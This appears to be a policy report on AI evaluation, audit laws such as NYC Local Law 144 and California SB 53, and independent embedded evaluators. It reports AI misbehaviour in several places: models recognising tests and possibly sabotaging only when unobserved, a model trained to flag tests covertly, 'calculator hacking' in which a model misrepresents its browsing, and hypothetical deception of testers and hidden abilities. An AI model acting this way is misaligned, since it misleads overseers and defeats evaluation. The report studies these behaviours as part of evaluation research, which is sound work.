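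Researchers can also look at a model's internal signals. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), these signals distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance in all six models. But a signal that separates two kinds of prompt may not show whether the model recognised a particular test. To study this, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal signals, and none reliably predicted when the symbol would appear.

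Making tests more realistic removes some of the clues that a model is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, copied the tools and working patterns of Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code. On ordinary tasks, even the best model could tell simulated sessions from real ones only 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But scenarios that offered a model the chance to sabotage safety research still looked like tests, perhaps because users rarely give models such work. Souly and colleagues argue that a model would probably be suspicious of the same tasks in real use too, so the test could still be a fair guide. They found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but acknowledge that a model might attempt it only when highly confident of not being caught.

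### Who is asking

In *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the nonprofit AI lab Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether AI models behave differently depending on who the user is. They gave Claude models the same tasks while changing the user's name, email address and job. The 280 identities were 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities and 70 ordinary members of the public. None of the tasks depended directly on who was asking.

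The average effects were small. When the user was named as a well-known person in AI, Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had just said was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users, and it graded other answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It refused borderline requests about equally often for both groups. Some names had larger effects. Claude was 7.3 percentage points less likely to respond with suspicion to borderline requests under the name of Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, and 14 points more likely to do so under the name of the linguist Emily Bender. The researchers stress that these differences are not evidence about the people themselves.

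Of 24 models from six families, 22 stated lower confidence when the user was identified as Askell. The newest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity or a possible test in less than 3% of their reasoning, so reading the reasoning wouldn't expose the effect.

The average shifts would rarely change an audit's verdict, and the study measured answers to fixed prompts rather than performance on important tasks. But the larger individual effects matter to embedded evaluators, who may work under names and email addresses that a model recognises. They could repeat some of their tests through ordinary customer accounts to see whether the results change.

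### Tests against each other, and against real use

The American standards agency NIST compared three kinds of test in a pilot of its ARIA programme. According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), prepared prompts are meant to confirm claimed abilities, red-teaming to put the application under stress, and field testing to examine how people use it. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan a meal and plan a trip. NIST (2025) published these example scores out of 10, where a higher score means more risk.

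| Application | Prepared prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, but each application's scores varied a lot between tests. The television guide scored best on prepared prompts and worst in field testing, while the meal planner did the opposite. The choice of questions may explain part of this. NIST used only three prepared prompts for the television guide and eight for the meal planner, several of them about allergies or raw meat, whereas field testers chose their own dietary needs. Because the field testers were carrying out assigned tasks, the pilot can't show which test best predicts what happens with real customers.

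Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared ChatGPT's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted instances of 20 kinds of bad behaviour in these replies. After the new model's release, the same grader counted them in real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

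The researchers checked whether each method had predicted the direction of change for behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. On the kinds of forbidden content that both methods covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, was right 54% of the time, little better than chance. This is strong evidence against treating a score on difficult prompts as a forecast.

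For GPT-5.4, the simulation did only about as well overall as an even simpler method, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, including eight of the 11 whose rates changed substantially. It therefore helped most when rates had changed, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

Its worst prediction concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of the error to differences between the test software and the live product. Without those differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Checking the live configuration against the tested one guards against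 configuration drift, and this result suggests it could also make predictions more accurate.

### Can old conversations reveal new problems?

The OpenAI results support continuing to test before release, with tests drawn from real use. Simulated conversations also looked much more like real ones to GPT-5.2 than conventional tests did. Outsiders rarely have access to a company's logs, but they can use public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. The errors were about 37 times larger for behaviours connected with agents, which use tools and carry out longer tasks, than for other behaviours. WildChat contains few such tasks.

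Evaluators can also ask people how they would use a system. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked 784 people from 49 countries how they would find out whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Only 31% asked directly in ambiguous situations, although earlier tests had relied heavily on direct questions such as "Are you a robot?". When the institute tried the participants' questions on 23 models, whether a model disclosed that it was an AI depended more on the wording and context than on which model it was.

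Agents are harder to test realistically because they change files and send requests to other systems, and a developer can't safely let an unreleased agent do this on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. Without extra help, its imitations fooled an AI judge 11.6% of the time. When the model was given the original session, a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing. A realistic response can still be wrong if the real system would have behaved differently.

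In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, two experts disagree about how much to rely on observing models in real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, doesn't trust test environments alone and wants to sample a model's behaviour when it shows no sign of detecting that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that sampling random interactions is enough, because "it doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen."

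Steinhardt's objection is strongest against sampling after release, when customers have already met the problem. Running a new model on old conversations partly answers it. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their method would have revealed it before that release. But they found this in hindsight, and for only one fairly common behaviour. Old conversations also can't show how customers will use a tool that didn't exist at the time. If the loan assistant gains the power to close applications, the bank's old records will contain no case of it doing so. The bank would need a hazard analysis to identify what could go wrong, and red-teaming to try to make it happen.

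A random sample is also likely to miss rare disasters. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. They suggest targeted sampling, with the estimate corrected to account for the targeting, but this still requires some idea of what to look for.

### The data that would settle it

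Researchers need predictions and outcomes for the same system. Before each release, an outside body could record what a benchmark, a red team, a user study and a simulation each predict about a specific failure, such as the share of the bank's refusal letters that are wrong. After the release, graders who didn't know the predictions would measure that failure in a random sample of real cases. The researchers would also record the system's exact configuration each time, so they could tell whether a wrong prediction came from a poor test or a changed product.

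The work would be expensive. Suppose 0.5% of refusal letters are wrong in tests, but 1% are wrong in real use. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to check about 4,700 letters from the test and as many from real use. They would have to repeat this for many releases from several developers, including releases with new tools or new groups of users.

The OpenAI study comes closest to this design, but it covers one company's product, and OpenAI's own models graded both the predictions and the outcomes. A failure that the grader can't detect would be missing from both, making the predictions look more accurate than they are. The main comparison also left out business customers, OpenAI's coding product and conversations with attached files.

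Each test would have to predict behavior better than the assumption that nothing will change. If tests did so even after major changes, their advocates would have good reason to rely on them when deciding whether to release a system. If they worked only for small updates, developers would have to introduce larger changes gradually and depend more on monitoring. Researchers can't wait for enough catastrophic failures to check predictions against, but they could test predictions about more common warning signs, such as a filter letting through a dangerous request or an agent using a tool without permission. They would still have to argue that those signs are connected to the catastrophe.

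## Do required audits and published frameworks change practice?

An evaluation that predicts real failures helps only if someone acts on the result. Laws that require audits, or that require companies to publish frameworks and follow them, are meant to force companies to act. Advocates expect these laws to change how companies build and run their systems, while sceptics in the tradition of Power and Edelman expect a lot of paperwork and little else. New York City's law on hiring tools is the fullest test of these predictions so far, and the results fit neither well, because few employers visibly produced even the paperwork.

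### What New York City makes employers publish

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that scores or sorts job applicants and candidates for promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has examined it for racial and gender bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the software.

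The audit centres on one calculation. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply through a tool, which sends 300 of the men and 210 of the women on to an interview. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate:

```
selection rate, men      300 / 1,000  =  30%
selection rate, women    210 / 1,000  =  21%
impact ratio, women      21% / 30%    =  0.70
```

The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

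American regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats any such ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. The tool in the example, at 0.70, falls below that threshold. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so it allows the employer to publish the ratio and go on using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

The law relies on publicity. Job seekers are supposed to avoid employers with biased tools, and employers are supposed to choose fairer tools to attract them. This works only if applicants find the published figures, understand them and have somewhere else to apply.

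### 391 employers, 18 audit reports

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) report that 155 students acting as job seekers searched for the required documents from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. Of those employers, 18 (5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (3%) a notice to candidates.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that counts a tool's score for 50% of the decision needs an audit, while one that uses the same tool but counts its score for 30% and an interview for 40% doesn't. Applicants can't see these weights, and the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's own view of whether it is covered.

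If the students found nothing on an employer's website, the employer might have no such tool, or might never have heard of the law. It might be waiting for an auditor, or have decided not to publish its audit. It might have sent its notices by email, or posted everything on a page the students missed. Only some of these would be breaches, and researchers can't tell them apart from outside, so they can count the employers that show they comply but not the ones that break the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

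Employers' freedom to decide also affects which results become public. The study's 13 distinct audit reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.80. An employer with a ratio of 0.70 has good reason to keep it private. The city can fine the employer up to $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 over a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and the published figure would help the plaintiff. Because the 96% covers only results that employers were willing to post, it is weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

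### What the published audits left out

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had 44 reports covering 116 audits, including audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applications, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

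Gerchick and colleagues concluded that the audits were inadequate as evaluations of bias, partly because of missing data. Many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose 400 men and 400 women do state their sex, and the tool selects 120 of the men (30%) and 100 of the women (25%). The impact ratio is 0.83, which is above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Another 200 applicants left the question blank, and the tool selected 20 of them. If all 200 were women, the true rate for women is 120 out of 600, or 20%, and the ratio falls to 0.67. That is an extreme assumption, but readers can't rule it out from the published audit. The team found that many tools could violate the four-fifths rule once the missing data are taken into account.

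Some audits also combined data in ways that readers couldn't follow. Pooling can hide a problem at one employer behind good results at another. Suppose a large employer has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants and selects 30% of both. A small employer using the same tool selects 30% of its 200 male applicants but only 15% of its 200 female applicants, so the women's selection rate divided by the men's is 0.50. The pooled ratio is 0.92, and a woman applying to the small employer couldn't tell from it that the employer selects women at half the rate of men.

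Auditors could use "test data" instead of records from real hiring, and the study found problems with how they did so. A tool may not treat future applicants the way it treats a set of sample CVs, which is again a question of ecological validity.

The statistic prescribed for scoring tools compares the share of each group that scores above the median, so an auditor could follow the law exactly and miss a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 15 men and five women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

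The law also leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, and it puts its duties on employers, although most of them rent their tools from vendors. Wright and colleagues point out that employers and their auditors usually lack access to the vendor's training data and the tool's inner workings. In earlier research cited by Gerchick and colleagues, auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the loose rules would let bad actors pick favourable data.

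Even tracking a single employer over time is difficult. The city keeps no public collection of audits, and some employers and auditors overwrote the previous audit by posting the new one at the same web address. To find out whether a tool had become fairer, a researcher would have needed to save a copy the year before.

### One problem or seventeen

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints. In June 2025, then-commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council that there had been few complaints. According to *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination, received no new resources to fill that gap when the law passed, and took an "education-first approach".

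In a December 2025 audit covering July 2023 to June 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the agency's enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the audit, reports that the agency reviewed the public postings of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same postings. These potential problems had not been proven to be violations, and some may have been at the same company. Because both reviews used the same material, access to information doesn't explain the difference. City staff had not used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

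Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that the agency received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Some complaints may have been lost, since 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the agency. But if real calls failed at the same rate, two complaints would mean only about eight attempts, in a city of more than eight million people. A better explanation is that applicants rarely know that a tool rejected them, or that the law might have required an audit of it.

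The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing companies and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. It has also become more aggressive in general. By May 2026 it had 409 staff and permission to employ 561, the most in its history. But *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), by Mayuga's successor, lists many enforcement actions, including ones against delivery apps, fast-food franchises and a used-car dealer, and none under Local Law 144. The testimony was a budget speech covering highlights, so there may have been smaller cases, or investigations that were not yet public.

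Employers' lawyers expect more enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients, names algorithmic decision-making as one of the agency's targets and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. If companies follow that advice, the prospect of enforcement will have prompted a step that two years of the law apparently did not. A City Council bill would add an office with its own online complaint portal, according to Hoodline.

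Local Law 144 made some information about hiring tools public and created business for auditors. None of these studies shows whether the law made hiring fairer, and Wright and colleagues think this can't be determined from the public evidence. An employer may have quietly dropped a biased tool after seeing its audit, and that success would not appear on any website. The studies provide good evidence that the law failed to make public who was using these tools, and weaker evidence about what happened inside the companies.

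### California makes a company's own promises binding

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also relies on publication. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025).

Each of these companies must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its systems from attack and makes decisions internally. It must review the framework every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, though the company may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details.

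The company must follow the framework as well as publish it. Before it deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a report with the results of its risk assessments, the role of any outside evaluators and the steps it took under the framework. It must also send the state assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) adds that the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework.

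A company that promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons, and then skips one, has therefore broken the law. This duty is stronger than New York's, which requires nothing further of an employer with a poor audit result. But, as with the Illinois audits, the company decides how much to promise. The law sets no common limit on risk, much as New York sets no pass mark for bias, and it may reward companies that write vague promises.

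A company can also change its promises, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models, arguing that pausing alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. Anyone scoring the company's adherence would have to say which version they used, because otherwise a company could improve its score by promising less.

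Advocates of tougher regulation at Americans for Responsible Innovation say in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California's SB 53 also lacks a systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. According to the document, Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, said that it "does a little, not enough".

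The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, defends the law's basic design. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the means to check it. *Trust but Verify* argues that this is better than fixing detailed rules before anyone understands the risks, or waiting until serious harm has happened. But it also lists the level of detail in frameworks as one of the design choices facing California, and says the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. So the first year has mostly tested whether a law can get companies to publish, and much less whether anyone can hold them to what they wrote.

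### Do developers keep their commitments?

The closest thing to a scorecard covers older, voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments the companies had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

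These scores measure public disclosure. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would get a zero, while one with mediocre security might score well by publishing an impressive account of it. The New York researchers had the same problem interpreting employers' failure to disclose. The scores still justify criticizing companies that asked for public trust and gave outsiders no way to check, but they don't show that 11 companies left their weights unprotected.

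A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, shows how hard it can be to establish a breach even when the documents are public. OpenAI treated the model as having "high" cybersecurity capability under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by not putting them in place. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were meant for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, which this model couldn't do, according to OpenAI's tests and internal experts.

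The dispute was over how to measure autonomy and what a sentence in OpenAI's framework meant, and OpenAI had both made the measurement and written the sentence. A court could settle the meaning by reading the framework, but it would need an expert with access to the test results to settle the measurement. An annual audit like the one Illinois will require from 2028 could help if the auditor interprets an ambiguous promise as an ordinary reader would have when the company published it.

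The evidence that frameworks have altered releases is better. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter standard from its framework, known as AI Safety Level 3, for the first time. The company could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it hadn't established that the model could. It therefore made the kind of change to the deployed system that the framework had described in advance, adding stronger filters and tighter protection for the model's weights.

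Anthropic might have added the filters without a framework, because it had other reasons to fear misuse of the model. Still, the framework appears to have shaped what the company did and when. It would be harder to show that a framework had delayed a release. Companies rarely publish their intended launch dates, so outsiders can't tell whether a safety test delayed a launch.

### When inspections and promises have worked elsewhere

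Researchers in older fields have measured practice more directly. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) studied California's workplace safety inspections in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. Inspectors usually go where something has recently gone wrong, and a workplace that has had an unusually bad year will often have a better one next, even without an inspection. But California also chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. The researchers compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen.

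The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries, and the cost of their injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or put firms out of business. This is the best evidence here that outside scrutiny can change what happens to people, because the researchers measured injuries rather than safety paperwork.

The result supports inspections backed by legal power. California's inspectors could enter workplaces, examine the machines and issue fines. Employers who post audit summaries in New York and developers who publish frameworks face nothing similar. The California inspectors also knew what to look for, such as a missing guard on a saw, and usually how to fix it, whereas an inspector at an AI company may find a fault that nobody knows how to fix.

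In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied a closer parallel to frontier AI frameworks. They followed American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to police their own compliance. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment, and less likely if they had poor records.

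These commitments were not randomly assigned, so the sites that made them may have differed from the others in ways the data didn't capture. Still, the pattern gives reason to expect frameworks to work at companies that wrote them before any law required it, and to doubt that a law will work without regular inspection. It also suggests that frameworks will have the least effect at the companies with the worst habits, which a regulator most needs to change. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary enforcement.

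### Scope, method and enforcement

Required audits can fail for several reasons, and each needs a different fix. The law may not cover the systems that cause harm. It may cover them but require a check that can't detect the harm. Or the law and the check may both be sound, but companies ignore them because nobody enforces them.

| Failure | Local Law 144 | Frontier developers | A study that would isolate it |
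|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | An employer gives the tool slightly less weight and escapes the law | A serious incident falls below the reporting threshold | Inspect a random sample, including those that say they aren't covered |
| Method | A ratio based on the median misses bias among the top scorers | The framework promises a test that can't detect the danger | Plant known faults and count how many the required check finds |
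| Enforcement | The city finds one problem where state auditors find 17 | Nobody routinely checks whether a company kept its promises | Assign inspections at random and measure what changes |

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is a clear failure of scope, because better enforcement of the law would have made no difference. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Newsom should have signed an earlier and broader bill instead of vetoing it.

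New York City could test whether its law's definition is too narrow by drawing 100 employers at random from those that have posted no audit on their websites, then examining their hiring software and how they use it. Suppose 40 of them let a tool influence who gets an interview. If only five of those tools meet the legal definition, the definition is the main problem, and the Council should widen it. If 35 do, the definition is adequate, and those employers need auditors or fines. Because the employers' websites would look the same in either case, the agency would need the power to see the records of employers that deny being covered. Vendors' customer lists would make the search much easier.

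Researchers could test the legally required audit method by building a hiring tool with a known bias, such as one that treats men and women alike except among the highest scorers. They would give it to several auditors, some doing only the calculation the law requires and others free to investigate as they liked. If the first group passed the tool and the second found the bias, enforcing the present law more strictly would produce more misleading reports. Evaluators could test a company's framework in a similar way, by training a model to have a dangerous ability and hide it, then checking whether the tests the company promised reveal that ability.

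The Californian design would work best for testing enforcement. The city would inspect a random half of the employers it already knows are covered, then compare the two halves a year later. If inspections raised the share with a proper audit from 50% to 70%, about 95 employers in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Because this would measure only paperwork, the city should also collect complete applicant records from both halves and calculate who got interviews, which would take more employers and much more work. If audits became common but the gap in interview rates between men and women stayed the same, that would be the strongest evidence yet for the sceptics' view.

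Frontier AI has too few companies for an experiment like that, but a regulator could randomise within each company. If a company's framework contains 40 checkable promises, an outside reviewer could estimate how many it keeps by drawing ten at random each quarter and asking for the logs, without saying in advance which ten. To test whether checking changes behaviour, the reviewer could announce which half of the promises, chosen at random, will be inspected over the next year, then examine all 40 at the end.

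To tell whether a framework changes releases, reviewers would need a record of what each company planned before the decision. Each company could file a sealed plan with the state before its final safety tests, giving the intended launch date, the safeguards and who would have access. After the launch, an independent reviewer would open the plan, compare it with the release and ask the company to explain every difference. A company could pad its plan with delays and safeguards it never needed, so the reviewer would also want to see the engineers' own schedules. If launches always matched the plans, even after worrying test results, it would be hard to argue that the framework was affecting the decision.

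## Can auditors stay independent of the companies they examine?

A reviewer who compares a company's sealed plans with its releases also needs the company's logs, some of its engineers' time and probably a desk in its office. The company can usually withdraw all of these. Auditors who work this closely with a company learn things they could not find out from outside, but they have more to lose by publishing a conclusion the company dislikes.

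Payment is the most familiar threat to an auditor's independence, because a bank that pays for its own audit can hire a more lenient auditor next year. But an evaluator who takes no money may still need an AI company's permission to see its next model, and may have friends there or hope to work there. Auditors are independent to the extent that none of this affects what they look for, conclude or publish.

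### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the arrangement. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

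The table compares three of these arrangements. The OpenAI terms come mainly from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six staff, from October 2026 | Six weeks, from early December 2026 | Six staff for four months |
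| Access | "Employee-like", with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety case documents | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, researchers |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
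| Publication | Anthropic can't veto a report | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Two reports, with limits on what staff say in conversation |

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because the partners are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but agrees that it falls short of the pledge. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason to grant the requests.

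OpenAI also has to approve each member of the Transluce team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Someone who will read a company's secrets should expect a security check. But OpenAI could use the same power to keep out a known critic, and the public would have no way of telling. Transluce could reduce this worry by publishing how many people OpenAI turned down, without naming them.

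The ban on publishing results about internal models could matter more than any redaction. Suppose Transluce found that a released model deceived its testers in 0.1% of trials and an internal one did so in 3%. It could publish only the first figure. Readers might conclude that OpenAI's models rarely deceive anyone, an abstraction error caused by the contract. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management would see both figures.

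Apollo can't publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation until OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for most of October, for example, Apollo might be able to verify this from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule keeps gossip and misunderstandings out of the reports, but it could also make engineers more cautious, since managers learn that someone made a remark when Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm it.

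Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. In a dispute, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, though it can also approach the committee directly. The committee is meant to be independent of management, but it is part of OpenAI's governance, so Transluce has no outside body to appeal to.

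The word "embedded" covers different relationships. METR plans to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed, and would set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. Its work may well make the models safer, but it should not count as an audit.

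### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The OpenAI pilots have not yet produced findings, but METR has published the results of a long study inside Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much faster the company is improving its models, and how much of the speedup comes from AI doing research. If models help build better models, a company could create a dangerous one before anyone has worked out how to test it.

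METR's review of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but it gave METR more access than METR had expected, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements of them.

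METR concluded, though not unanimously, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of them fitted the data about equally well. Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to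 benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR's best guess, which it called substantially uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even with such a speedup, an engineer who can write an experiment in an hour may still wait a week for the computers to run it.

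### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and compared it with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

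The public sentence fairly stated the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how easily it could be wrong. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Making this criticism required access to more than the public report.

The difference matters because Anthropic's own safety policy sets its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its share offering documents, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, although she did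 not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted material.

METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's estimate of "about twice" doesn't settle whether they had, because METR compared against the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, and the policy's baseline could be a different rate.

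These findings are some evidence of METR's independence, but they vary in how much they would have hurt Anthropic. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that it is improving its products twice as fast. A suggestion that it might have misjudged its own warning threshold is less welcome. METR's May review, which found that Anthropic's February report didn't support its own conclusion, is better evidence still. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and advised readers to use the original. If evaluators always published both versions, outsiders could see whether a company had talked them into softening a criticism.

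### The missing evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

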